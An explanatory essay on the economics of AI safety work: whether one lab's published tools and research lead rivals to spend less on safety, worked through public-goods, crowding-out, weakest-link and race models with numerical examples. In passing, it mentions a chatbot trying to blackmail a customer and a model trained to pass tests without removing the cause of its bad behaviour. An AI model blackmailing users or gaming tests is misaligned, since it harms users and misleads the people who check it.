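# Does One AI Lab's Free Safety Work Lead Its Rivals to Spend Less on Safety?

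## What labs give away and what crowding out means

Companies that develop advanced AI systems compete for customers, staff and money, but some also give away safety work. They publish research on how models fail, release the software they use to test models, and post test questions that other developers can use. Supporters of this practice hope that less careful developers will use the work to build safer systems. The risk is that a developer that gets safety work free will do less of its own.

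Suppose a lab publishes a tool for checking whether a model will help someone build a weapon. A competitor had planned to have three engineers spend six months building such a tool, but it downloads the free one and drops the project. The effect on safety depends largely on what those engineers do next. If they work on another safety problem, the competitor has both the tool and their new work. If they help make the next model more capable, the competitor ends up with that improvement and roughly the same safety tool it would have had anyway.

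A *safety good* is a research finding, tool, dataset or evaluation that lowers the risk from AI systems and that developers other than its maker can use. The lab that pays for it and gives it away is the *provider*. A competitor that can use it is a *rival*, and a rival that spends little on safety is a *laggard*. *Crowding out* happens when the gift causes a rival to reduce its own safety spending. Economists who study charity use the same term. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) sets out the basic case, in which donors who care only about how much a charity has to spend respond to a government grant by cutting their own gifts until the charity's total is back where they wanted it.

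### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition of non-rivalry and credits non-excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A loaf of bread has neither property. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn people away, so the film is a "club good".

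Free riders benefit from a good and leave others to pay for it. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally are each willing to pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Bob pays for everything, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. So Bob does better by not paying, whether Sally pays (he gains 100 instead of 25) or doesn't (he gains nothing instead of losing 50). Sally can reason the same way, so the station doesn't get built.

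The same reasoning applies to two labs in place of Bob and Sally and a testing tool in place of the station. If a third lab gives the tool away, it displaces no spending, because neither of the two was going to pay for it. But if the tool costs 80, each lab would build it alone if it had to and be 20 ahead, though it would much prefer to get the tool free and be 100 ahead. A gift then removes 80 of planned spending from any lab that was going to build the tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a similar case, in which someone who would dodge their share of the cost of a police force for millions might still join a local patrol if there were no police. Frontier AI has few developers, and each has a lot at stake in its own models, so some of them may well be like the person who would join the patrol. A laggard is more like Bob, because it was going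 to spend little and so has little to cut.

Labs are likely to do too little safety work to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may not have enough reason to pay to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that research has upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to others, so exploratory safety research is probably in short supply.

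Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early version of this reasoning in AI governance in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, where they described a collective action problem. When one company cuts back on safety to move faster, its competitors see their own chances drop and cut back too. They all end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. The proposed remedies included joint safety research, shared datasets and common benchmarks. They expected that with joint research, companies would lose less by being careful when others are not, and gain less by being careless. If that is right, shared safety work should make rivals more willing to be careful, which is the reverse of crowding out. They had no data on what companies had done to support the argument.

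By 2024 several international statements were describing AI safety, or knowledge about it, as a global public good, including one from a meeting of AI scientists in Venice and the final report of a United Nations advisory body. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) reviewed these statements in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the Oxford Martin School published in March 2025. They describe a free-rider problem in which companies and states may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others invest. They also warn that the public-good label could discourage private research, since companies would have to share their advances while paying for the work. This would affect the companies that fund the research, so it differs from crowding out, in which companies that receive the research spend less on their own.

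### Which safety work fits the description

A published finding best fits the definition of a public good, because nobody can take it back and any number of labs can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from a particular steam engine, which is not. The same distinction applies between a method of detecting deception in a model and the detector that a lab has built into its own product.

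Open-source testing tools are close to a pure public good. Blomquist and colleagues note that developers can share them widely without any loss of value, though somebody has to maintain them. Shared evaluations are similar, but a model trained on the test questions can pass without being any safer.

The safety training that a lab gives its own model is mostly a private good, because rivals can't use it unless the lab shares the model or the training data. The public also gains when that model behaves well. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they use anyone's tools, so a rival can free-ride on a provider without downloading anything. The people, money and computing power that go into safety work are purely private goods. An engineer who builds a testing tool can't spend the same hours on something else, which is why it matters so much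 where the three engineers go.

Some safety work is useful for other things as well. According to Blomquist and colleagues, labs can separate harmful-content monitors, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms from advances in capability. They think alignment research (work on getting systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and methods that make a system more reliable are much harder to separate. A lab that gives away a reliability method may make its rivals' products better as well as safer.

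Giving away safety work can also serve a lab's own interests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, points to research products that developers would benefit from sharing.

### The crowd-out rate

The *crowd-out rate* is the fall in rivals' own safety spending for each unit the provider gives. If the provider gives 10 units and rivals cut 4, the rate is 0.4, and total safety effort rises by 6 units instead of 10. A gift of G at a crowd-out rate of r adds G × (1 − r) to the total.

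| Response to a gift of 10 | Change in rivals' own spending | Crowd-out rate | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding out | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Partial crowding out | −4 | 0.4 | +6 |
| Full crowding out | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Crowding in | +3 | −0.3 | +13 |

*Crowding in* is a rise in rivals' own safety spending caused by the gift, and it makes the rate negative. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, an IZA World of Labor review of the evidence on charities, gives reasons why full crowding out might not happen. Donors who enjoy giving, or who want to be seen giving, will not treat the government's money as a perfect substitute for their own. Some may even give more because they take the grant as a sign that the charity is needed and well run. A rival might likewise take a free safety tool as evidence that the problem is real and that work on it can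 succeed.

The crowd-out rate for safety goods can exceed 1. In the basic charity case, a dollar of grant money replaces one dollar of donations. A free safety tool can replace the same tool at every lab that was going to build one. If the tool costs 10 to build and three rivals had each budgeted 10 for it, giving it away can remove 30 of rivals' spending, a crowd-out rate of 3. Total safety spending then falls by 20, although every lab still has the tool.

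### Spending, safety and risk

A drop of 20 in rivals' safety spending does not by itself mean that their systems are less safe, because a rival that stops duplicating work can spend less and have an equally safe system. The crowd-out rate measures only spending, not how safe rivals' systems are or how much total risk everybody faces.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, proves a version of this for companies that build products on a supplier's model. Both sides can pay for safety training. The supplier's training helps every customer, while a customer's own training helps only that customer. Each customer adds safety data until a further unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents, which gives it a target level, K. If the supplier has trained on n units, those are worth n^ρ to the customer, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the supplier's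 data carry over to the customer's task. The customer then adds

k = max(0, K − n^ρ).

If K is 10 and ρ is one half, n units of the supplier's data count as √n units of a customer's own. When n is 16, the supplier's data count as 4 units and each customer adds 6. If n rises to 36, they count as 6 and each customer adds 4. With ten customers, the supplier has added 20 units and the customers have cut 20 in total. If every unit costs the same, this is full crowding out, but each customer's model is as safe as before. Once n reaches 100, customers add nothing, so any further data from the supplier make their models safer. This result is reassuring, but Tsoy models a supplier and its customers rather than competing labs, and leaves out catastrophic risk.

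Total risk also depends on how many systems developers release, how capable those systems are and how early they come out. Suppose a gift halves the chance that any one of a rival's systems causes a serious accident, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Getting a system ready for release now costs the rival less, so it releases three systems instead of one. The chance of at least one accident rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent, even though each system is safer. This is called *backfire*, which means that total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the gift.

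Sharing safety work can also backfire without any cut in safety spending. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that privately learns of a hazard and decides whether to publish proof of it. The proof helps people protect themselves. But hazards and progress tend to go together, so a competitor can also take the proof as a sign that the lab's research is going well, and may speed up in response. The labs with the most valuable leads therefore have the strongest reason not to publish.

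### The missing baseline

Crowding out, crowding in and backfire are all differences between what happened and what would have happened without the gift, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation Report* (2024), a study for the UK's public research funder, notes that evaluation in general has this problem, so evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual.

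Last year's budget is a poor substitute for what a rival would have spent without the gift, because its spending might have grown anyway. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If a rival's safety budget grew at that pace from 5 last year, it would reach 20 this year without a gift. If the rival instead receives a gift of 10 and spends 16, the gift has crowded out 4. Comparing 16 with last year's 5 would wrongly suggest that the gift crowded in 11.

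One lab's free safety work and its rivals' safety spending can rise together without one causing the other. Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both want to send more to the Red Cross. Both sums rise, so the government's grant appears to have attracted the donations. A newly discovered danger in AI models could produce the same pattern. If one lab publishes a tool for dealing with the danger and its rivals spend more on the same problem, both may be responding to the danger.

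Even the figure of 16 is hard to find out. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites estimates that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's, but those shares combine some safety work with other research and development. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead, which misses unpublished work. If a rival dropped an unpublished testing project and moved its three engineers to capabilities research, neither measure would change.

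## Substitution: the rival counts the gift as part of its own safety effort

Nobody can observe what a rival would have spent on safety without a gift, but economists can predict it with the model behind the basic charity case, in which donors care only about the total a charity receives. Each donor divides a fixed income between the charity and everything else. Similarly, an AI developer has a budget, w, and spends g on safety and the rest on other things, such as making its models more capable. It cares about G, the total of its own safety spending and everyone else's. A gift raises G, so the model predicts that a rival will treat the gift like safety work it had paid for itself and cut its own safety spending.

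Because the rival's budget is fixed, whatever it spends on moving faster, it can't spend on making its systems safer. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a recent model that starts from the same tradeoff for firms racing to build human-level AI.

### One rival and a gift of 10

Suppose the rival picks g to make this as large as possible:

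a ln(g + G₀) + (1 − a) ln(w − g)

Here G₀ is the safety work that others have paid for, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the rival puts on safety. The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before, and so is each extra unit of everything else. The rival does best when the last unit it spends on safety is worth exactly as much as the last unit it spends elsewhere:

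a / (g + G₀) = (1 − a) / (w − g)

Solving for g gives

g = a·w − (1 − a)·G₀.

Varian (1990) works through the same case in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*. If w is 100 and a is 0.2, a rival that receives no gift spends 20 on safety. A gift of 10 cuts that by 8, to 12. The crowd-out rate is 0.8, and total safety spending rises from 20 to 22.

Treating the gift as extra income gives the same answer. The rival now has 110, its own 100 plus the gift of 10, and wants to spend a fifth of that, 22, on safety. The gift covers 10, so the rival pays the other 12. That leaves it 8 more than before for other things.

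### The neutrality theorem

Now suppose a government taxes the rival 10 and spends it on safety. The rival's budget falls to 90, and its own safety spending falls to 18 − 8 = 10. Total safety spending is still 20, and the rival still has 80 for everything else, so the only change is that the government now does half the safety spending.

This is one case of a general result that economists call the neutrality theorem. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income between people who all contribute to a public good leaves their total contribution unchanged. Take two labs that each have a budget of 100 and put a weight of 0.2 on safety. Each spends 11.1 on safety, for a total of 22.2. If an investor moves 5 from the first lab to the second, the first cuts its safety spending to 6.1 and the second raises its own to 16.1.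 The total is still 22.2, and each lab has the same 88.9 as before for other things.

The theorem holds even if the labs have different preferences. In Warr's proof, the total G determines how much each contributor wants to spend on everything else. With a weight of 0.2, for instance, a lab wants to spend four times G on other things. Adding up the contributors' budgets shows that their total income equals G plus the sum of what they want to spend elsewhere at that G. This equation includes only the group's total income, so G can't depend on how that income is divided among them.

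A provider's gift differs from the tax because the money comes from outside the rival's budget. It makes the rival richer, and the rival spends a fifth of the extra money on safety, so the rate is 0.8 rather than 1. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues similarly that if extra capability is worth less and less to an AI developer, anything that makes the developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. The essay adds that the effect is weaker in practice because capability advances leak between companies.

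This income effect is small for a company that spends a small share of its budget on safety. In this model, the crowd-out rate for a single rival is 1 − a, so a weight of a = 0.02 gives a rate of 0.98, as long as the rival still has safety spending to cut.

### Where the theorem could fail for AI

Neutrality, where a transfer leaves total safety spending unchanged, depends on everyone affected contributing both before and after the transfer. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, found that larger transfers change who contributes, and so change the total. Moving 5 from a lab that spends nothing on safety to one that puts a weight of 0.2 on it will normally raise the total.

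Warr's proof also covers only one public good, while AI safety includes several. One lab might pay for testing tools and another for research on keeping models secure from theft. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the work that followed, describes how the result can still hold if some contributors fund more than one good. Suppose a third lab pays for both kinds of work, and money moves from the first lab to the second. The first lab cuts its spending on testing, the second spends more on security, and the third shifts money from security to testing, leaving both totals unchanged. Without the third lab, total spending would fall on testing and rise on security.

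*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails when contributors take account of how their own decisions affect relative prices. That seems likely in AI, where a few large companies hire from a small pool of researchers. A lab that closes a safety team could make it cheaper for its competitors to hire one.

The gift must also do the same job as the rival's own spending. A testing tool that the provider designed for its own models might be only half as useful to a rival. If a gift that cost the provider 10 is worth 5 to the rival, the rival cuts its spending by 4, from 20 to 16. The crowd-out rate is 0.4, measured against what the provider spent. But the rival ends up with safety work worth 21 to it, compared with 22 if the gift had suited its models, so a lower crowd-out rate doesn't always mean more safety work.

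People's behavior in the laboratory is fairly close to what the theorem predicts. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that moved income between members of a group. Total contributions stayed the same, though individuals adjusted theirs by less than the theory predicts.

### Several rivals

Crowding out is worse with three rivals than with one. Each has a budget of 100 and a weight of 0.2, and each now counts the other two rivals' spending as well as the provider's. Before the gift, the rivals already rely heavily on each other, so each spends 7.7, for a total of 23.1. After a gift of 10, each spends 4.6, and the total including the gift is 23.8. The rivals' combined spending has fallen by 9.2, a crowd-out rate of 0.92, so the gift has raised the total by less than 1.

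All this assumes that the rivals benefit from one another's safety spending as much as from their own. If only the provider shares its work, each rival behaves as if it were the only one. Each cuts its spending from 20 to 12, so the three together cut 24 in response to a gift of 10. The crowd-out rate is 2.4, but each rival can now use 22 units of safety work, up from 20.

### The corner

Crowding out stops at the *corner*, the point where the rival's own safety spending reaches zero. In the example with one rival, this happens when G₀ reaches a·w / (1 − a), which is 20 / 0.8 = 25. Each unit given beyond 25 adds one unit to the total. A gift of 50 displaces all 20 of the rival's spending but still raises the total from 20 to 50, so the average crowd-out rate is 20 / 50 = 0.4.

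A laggard reaches the corner with a much smaller gift. With the same budget of 100 but a weight of only 0.02, it spends 2 on safety without a gift and reaches the corner at a gift of about 2. A gift of 10 therefore raises its total safety from 2 to 10, while the same gift raises the more careful rival's only from 20 to 22. A laggard that already spends nothing on safety has no spending to crowd out, although it may respond in other ways, such as releasing its models sooner.

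The model also implies that laggards will quite often spend nothing on safety, because they can rely on other labs' spending. Suppose one lab has a weight of 0.2 and spends 20. A second lab with the same budget will then spend nothing unless its own weight is above about 0.17, so a lab only somewhat less concerned about safety than the first can end up spending nothing. A gift to such a laggard can't reduce its safety spending, because the first lab's spending has already reduced it to zero.

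But a gift can displace safety spending that a laggard hasn't started yet, because labs grow. Faias and colleagues derive the minimum income at which someone starts to contribute, which rises with the amount others provide. Suppose a laggard with a weight of 0.2 has a budget of 100 and can already use 25 units of free safety work. It spends nothing on safety, and a further gift of 10 changes nothing this year. Next year its budget grows to 150, and it spends 2 on safety instead of the 10 it would have spent without the gift. Anyone who compared its safety budget just before and just after the gift would have seen zero both times and concluded that there was no crowding out.

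### When the provider moves first

The model so far treats the size of the gift as fixed. But a provider that knows how its rivals will react might decide to give less, or nothing. Varian found that when one contributor commits to an amount before the other chooses, total contributions are never higher than when both choose at the same time, and are often lower.

The two labs with weights of 0.2 show why. When they choose at the same time, each spends 11.1. If the first lab can commit in advance, it does best by spending nothing, because the second lab will then spend 20. Total safety spending falls from 22.2 to 20, and the first lab keeps all of its 100 for other things.

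A lab that cares much more about safety than its rival does will still pay for it. Varian gives a simpler example in which each extra dollar spent on other things is worth the same, so there is no income effect. Each dollar the first contributor gives then reduces the other's contribution by a dollar, until the other gives nothing. The first contributor pays for everything if the other values the public good less than about 37 percent as much as the first does. Above that threshold, the first does better to spend nothing and let the other pay. So if providers considered only their own payoffs, they would give mostly when they expected little from their rivals, and their gifts would displace little. Real providers have other reasons to publish, so the example is weak evidence about how much any particular gift displaces.

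A provider often won't know how much a rival would have spent without the gift. Varian shows that the provider should then multiply the benefit of one more unit by the probability that the rival would have spent less than the provider is already giving. Suppose a rival is equally likely to have planned to spend nothing or 20. With one-for-one crowding out, a gift of 10 adds 10 in the first case and nothing in the second, for an average of 5.

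### Private returns

Economists have doubted for decades that anyone gives in the way this model describes. Bernheim (1986) showed that the model has untenable implications if people care about their own contributions only for their effect on the total. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that in the model the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows, which is very different from real charitable giving. Frontier AI has too few developers for that result to apply directly, but the model's poor record with charities is a reason to be cautious about its crowd-out rate of 0.92.

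In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) modeled the enjoyment of giving as a "warm glow", which means others' contributions only partly crowd out a giver's own. An *impure public good* has this structure because it benefits everyone but also gives its maker a private benefit that others' contributions cannot replace.

A company doesn't need a warm glow to be in this position. Its safety spending might win customers, protect it from lawsuits, attract staff who want to work on safety, or give it a product that does what users ask. To put these returns into the model, split the weight of 0.2 in half, with 0.1 on total safety and 0.1 on the rival's own spending:

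0.1 ln(g + G₀) + 0.1 ln g + 0.8 ln(100 − g)

With no gift, the rival still spends 20. With a gift of 10, it does best where

0.1 / (g + 10) + 0.1 / g = 0.8 / (100 − g),

which simplifies to g² − 11g − 100 = 0, so g is about 16.9. The crowd-out rate is 0.31. However large the gift, the rival never spends less than about 11, because the private returns alone make that much worth paying for.

| Gift | Own spending if only the total matters | Total | Own spending with private returns | Total |
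|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 16.9 | 26.9 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 13.1 | 63.1 |

Adding more rivals now has the opposite effect. Three rivals with these weights spend 14.3 each without a gift and 13.7 each with a gift of 10, a combined crowd-out rate of only 0.18. Each can already use the other two rivals' work, so it spends its own money mostly for the private return, which the gift doesn't change.

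How far this applies to a real lab depends on where its private returns come from. Customers and courts mostly care how a product behaves, and a free tool can improve that as well as one the lab builds itself. If a free tool stops a lab's chatbot from insulting people, the lab has no reason to build its own fix. But a lab needs a safety team to attract researchers who want to work on safety, and it gains in-house skill only by doing some of the work itself. Only returns like these last two belong in the term for the rival's own spending, so a weight of 0.1 may be too high for a lab that cares about safety mainly to avoid embarrassing products.

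### Commercial incentives as a thermostat

Private returns can make crowding out worse if they depend on how the product behaves. A company has commercial reasons to do some safety work, since a harmful product can damage its brand and lead to lawsuits or regulation. It will keep paying for such work until another dollar spent on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. This determines how much commercially useful safety work the company wants in total, so when outsiders supply some of it, the company does less itself.

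Suppose a company values spending on preventing harmful answers more than spending on capabilities for the first $20 million, and less after that. If a provider publishes work that would have cost the company $8 million to do, the company spends only $12 million and ends up with as much safety work as it would have had without the gift. This is crowding out at a rate of 1, and the same can happen at every company that uses the gift. The standard model predicts this when safety is a small part of the budget, because the income effect is then close to zero.

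According to the same argument, more ambitious work avoids this problem. A company might see no commercial benefit in studying how to control systems far more capable than any that exist, and so spend nothing on it. If a provider does that research, it displaces none of the company's spending. The same company can be at the corner on long-term research while still far from it on preventing harmful answers.

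This is a plausible account of who does what, and it gives a funder reason to ask whether a company would have done the work anyway within a few months. But the conclusion that ordinary safety work has almost no effect depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The value of another dollar of capabilities work has to stay about the same when the company has more money to spend on it. This assumption is reasonable if the gift is small relative to the company's whole budget. The company also has to notice the gift and adjust to it. Many companies set budgets by team and by year. If a free tool saves a safety team two months of work, the team may simply start its next project, and the company would spend as much on safety as before. A larger or longer-lasting gift is more likely to affect how many people the company hires the following year.

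The outside work also has to be a close substitute for the company's own. A researcher who worries about catastrophe and a product team that worries about bad publicity may tackle the same problem but produce different work. The product team could train a model to stop showing a bad behaviour in tests without removing the cause. If a better method from outside replaces that work, safety can improve even though spending falls by the full value of the gift. The gift also must not make further safety work more valuable to the company, because the company would then want to do more of it.

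Finally, a gift can displace a company's own safety work only if the company is already doing some of the same work. Companies with little commercial reason to care about a danger do little about it, so outside help displaces very little. If an accident then frightens their customers, they will want to do more themselves, and outside help will displace more. The same gift could therefore add a lot to safety one year and much less the next.

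### Why labs share safety work and still do too little

A company may help its competitors partly because customers find it hard to tell which lab's products are safer. If one company's chatbot can't solve a problem, a competitor can show that its own can, and the customer switches. Serious safety failures are rarer. If a chatbot tries to blackmail a customer, a competitor can't easily prove that its own chatbot never would, so the customer may give up on AI products altogether. The whole industry then loses business, including companies that did nothing wrong, and in the worst case, a catastrophe, it has no customers left.

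Suppose four labs share a market, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost each of the four 30 in lost business. A safety project costs 14 and would cut the expected number of accidents at one lab by 0.1. A lab that keeps the project to itself gains 0.1 × 30 = 3, so it won't pay for it. If sharing costs nothing and the method works equally well at all four labs, expected accidents fall by 0.4 in total and the lab that pays gains 0.4 × 30 = 12. Sharing therefore raises the lab's gain from 3 to 12, but that is still less than the cost of 14, so no lab funds the project, even though the four together would gain 48. If the project cost 10, one lab would pay for it and give it away.

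One objection is that much safety research goes into deciding when a model should refuse a request, and customers notice the results. They can give two chatbots the same harmless question and find out within minutes if one refuses too often. To them, a model that won't answer is no better than one that can't. Better judgement about refusals therefore helps sell a model, so a lab has good reason to pay for it and less reason to give it to competitors. This is persuasive for refusals, but they are a smaller part of safety work than they once were, and customers can't easily compare products on failures that almost never happen.

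If customers can't tell which lab is safer, they can't reward a rival for its own safety spending, so the rival cares relatively more about the safety of the whole industry. This moves its response to a gift from the 0.31 case towards the 0.8 case. So the kinds of safety work that labs are most willing to give away may also be the kinds that rivals are most likely to cut in response, unless those rivals were already spending nothing on them.

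## Complementarity: the gift makes a rival's own safety work more worthwhile

The substitution model adds every lab's safety work into one total, so a rival no longer has to do the work that another lab supplies. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares this sum with two other ways that separate efforts can combine. Under one of them, a rival can respond to another lab's safety work by doing more itself.

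### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Under the *sum* rule, only the labs' total contribution matters. A shared collection of prompts that trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers roughly follows this rule. If labs need about 1,000 prompts and one lab supplies 600, the others have to find only about 400.

Under the *weakest-link* rule, only the lowest effort matters. Someone who wants help making a weapon can try several chatbots and use whichever has the poorest safeguards. If the chatbots are all equally capable, stronger safeguards on the others make no difference.

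Under the *best-shot* rule, only the highest effort matters. Suppose several labs are looking for a way to detect deception in models, and each will publish what it finds. Everyone will use the best method, so the second-best one adds very little.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out how one contributor responds to another under each rule. Suppose a provider is willing to build its safeguards up to a level of 10, and a rival up to 6. Under the sum rule, each unit the provider supplies displaces one of the rival's, up to 6. Under the weakest-link rule, the rival matches the provider. When the provider goes from 2 to 4, so does the rival, because spending to go above 2 is no longer wasted. This is crowding in, with a crowd-out rate of −1. The matching stops at 6, and anything the provider adds beyond that changes neither the rival's behavior nor the public's safety. Under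 the best-shot rule, the contributor with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work.

In the substitution model, a provider that commits in advance may give less and leave the work to its rival. Under the weakest-link rule, two labs that choose at the same time can get stuck at any level from 0 to 6, since neither gains by going higher alone. But a provider that moves first can choose 6 and expect the rival to follow. Having more labs makes the outcome worse, because the least concerned of ten labs will probably care less than the least concerned of three.

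Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions come closest to the ideal under the weakest-link rule, fall further short under the sum rule, and fall furthest short under the best-shot rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people in a laboratory and found the predicted pattern. Published research is often close to a best shot, so these results are discouraging, although much of the work it displaces would have been duplication.

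### When one disaster hurts every lab

Suppose any lab could cause a disaster that ruins all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of each lab's own chance of not causing one. A rival with 100 at stake can raise its own chance from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other lab's chance is 0.5, the overall chance rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which is worth 5 to the rival. If the other lab's chance is 0.9, the overall chance rises from 0.72 to 0.81, which is worth 9. A rival that would have to pay 7 for the improvement will pay only if the other lab is fairly safe, because preventing its own disaster does it little good if another lab will probably ruin it anyway.

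Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied the same problem with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it has no time to check bags transferred from the other airline. In their example, whose probabilities are far higher than real ones, a bomb costs an airline 1,000. There is a 20 percent chance of one in its own unscreened bags and a 10 percent chance of one in bags from an unscreened partner. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 on average, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, the plane may blow up whatever the first airline does, and screening saves only 180. So if each expects the other to screen, both do, at a cost of 185 each. If each expects the other not to, neither does, and they lose 280 each on average.

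With ten airlines, none of which screens, one airline would still pay up to about 181 for screening, because each dangerous bag can end up on only one plane. The incentive is weaker in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and ten machines, an owner surrounded by unprotected machines would pay only about 77 for protection, and the figure approaches zero as the network grows. An AI catastrophe that hits every lab is more like the computer infection than the dangerous bag, so a careful lab among many careless ones does little to improve its own chance of survival.

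In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the analysis to participants who differ, and gave conditions under which one participant's decision leads the rest to follow. Suppose the provider and two rivals each have 100 at stake, which they all lose if any of them causes a disaster. Each lab has a 0.8 chance of not causing one, and can pay to raise that chance to 0.9. While the others stay at 0.8, the improvement is worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 to a lab. It would cost one rival 7 and the other 8, so neither pays. If the provider improves its own system anyway, the improvement becomes worth 7.2 to each rival, and the one facing a cost of 7 pays for it. The improvement is then worth 8.1 to the last lab, which pays its 8.

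Other people's precautions can also make your own less worthwhile, as in Kunreuther and Heal's example of vaccination. If you can catch a disease only from other people and they have all had the vaccine, you don't need it. Similarly, a lab that defends its servers against other labs' misbehaving models needs those defences less as the models become safer.

Complementarity through a shared disaster is also weak unless disaster is fairly likely. If the other lab's chance of not causing one rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the value of the rival's own improvement rises only from 9.8 to 9.9. Even when the risk is very high, one lab's caution may not make the others much more cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs whose race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other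 two slow only part of the way to that pace. How they respond depends on how the market rewards the lab that wins the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) leaves more room for restraint. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but both race if they are far above it. This resembles the multiplicative case, in which care is worth less when disaster is already likely. It also suggests that free safety research could slow a race if it raised the threshold enough for both firms to pause, though this is speculative because nothing anyone does in the model affects the threshold.

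### A safer provider is not the same as a free tool

In all of these examples, a rival does more safety work because another lab's own system has become safer. The other lab can have this effect by using a new safety tool itself, without publishing it. If it publishes the tool, the rival can use it too, and the tool may then replace work the rival would have done.

Suppose a provider has used a new tool to raise its own chance of not causing a disaster to 0.9. Its rival's chance is 0.8, and the rival would pay 7 to reach 0.9 because the improvement is worth 9 to it. If the provider publishes the tool and it raises the rival's chance to 0.9 for free, the rival saves the 7. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is 0.81 with or without publication. If reaching 0.9 would have cost the rival 10, it would have stayed at 0.8, so publication raises the overall chance from 0.72 to 0.81.

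Some tools make a rival's safety researchers more productive instead of doing their work for them. Suppose a rival spends 20 on safety, and free software doubles what each unit of spending achieves. If the rival has a fixed target, such as passing a particular test, it can now spend 10 and still reach the target. In the logarithmic model of the substitution case, it still spends 20 and gets twice as much safety. If the benefit grows with the square root of the amount of safety, and money is always worth the same to the rival, it raises its spending to 40. A better tool is therefore more likely to increase a rival's spending when the rival still has a lot to gain from further safety.

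### Safety spending in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, combine a shared disaster with a race for a prize. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the lab puts into performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each, and α and β measure how fast results grow with computing power. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is negative, better performance goes along with more safety, which could be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy a capable car that crashes.

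The safety level s is the odds that a lab doesn't cause a disaster, so a lab with an s of 4 avoids causing one with probability 4/5. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every lab loses d. In one version any lab can cause the disaster, so the chance of avoiding it is the product of the labs' chances of not causing one, as before. In the other version only the winner can cause it.

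Jensen and colleagues find that, in the model, cheaper computing power for everyone makes identical labs safer only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1. A lab that quadruples both kinds of spending then doubles its performance. If its safety odds start at 4, they rise to about 5.7 when θ is 0.5, stay at 4 when θ is 1, and fall to 2 when θ is 2.

In the model, giving a discount only to the more cautious lab usually reduces risk if that lab is much more cautious than its competitor, but often makes disaster more likely if it is only slightly more cautious. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, explains why. The competitor takes more risks to catch up, whereas the cautious lab would have been less willing to do that if the competitor had received the discount. A large enough discount avoids this problem because the competitor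 can no longer keep up, so the favored lab can win the race and still spend plenty on safety. A moderate discount may leave the competitor close enough to try to catch up.

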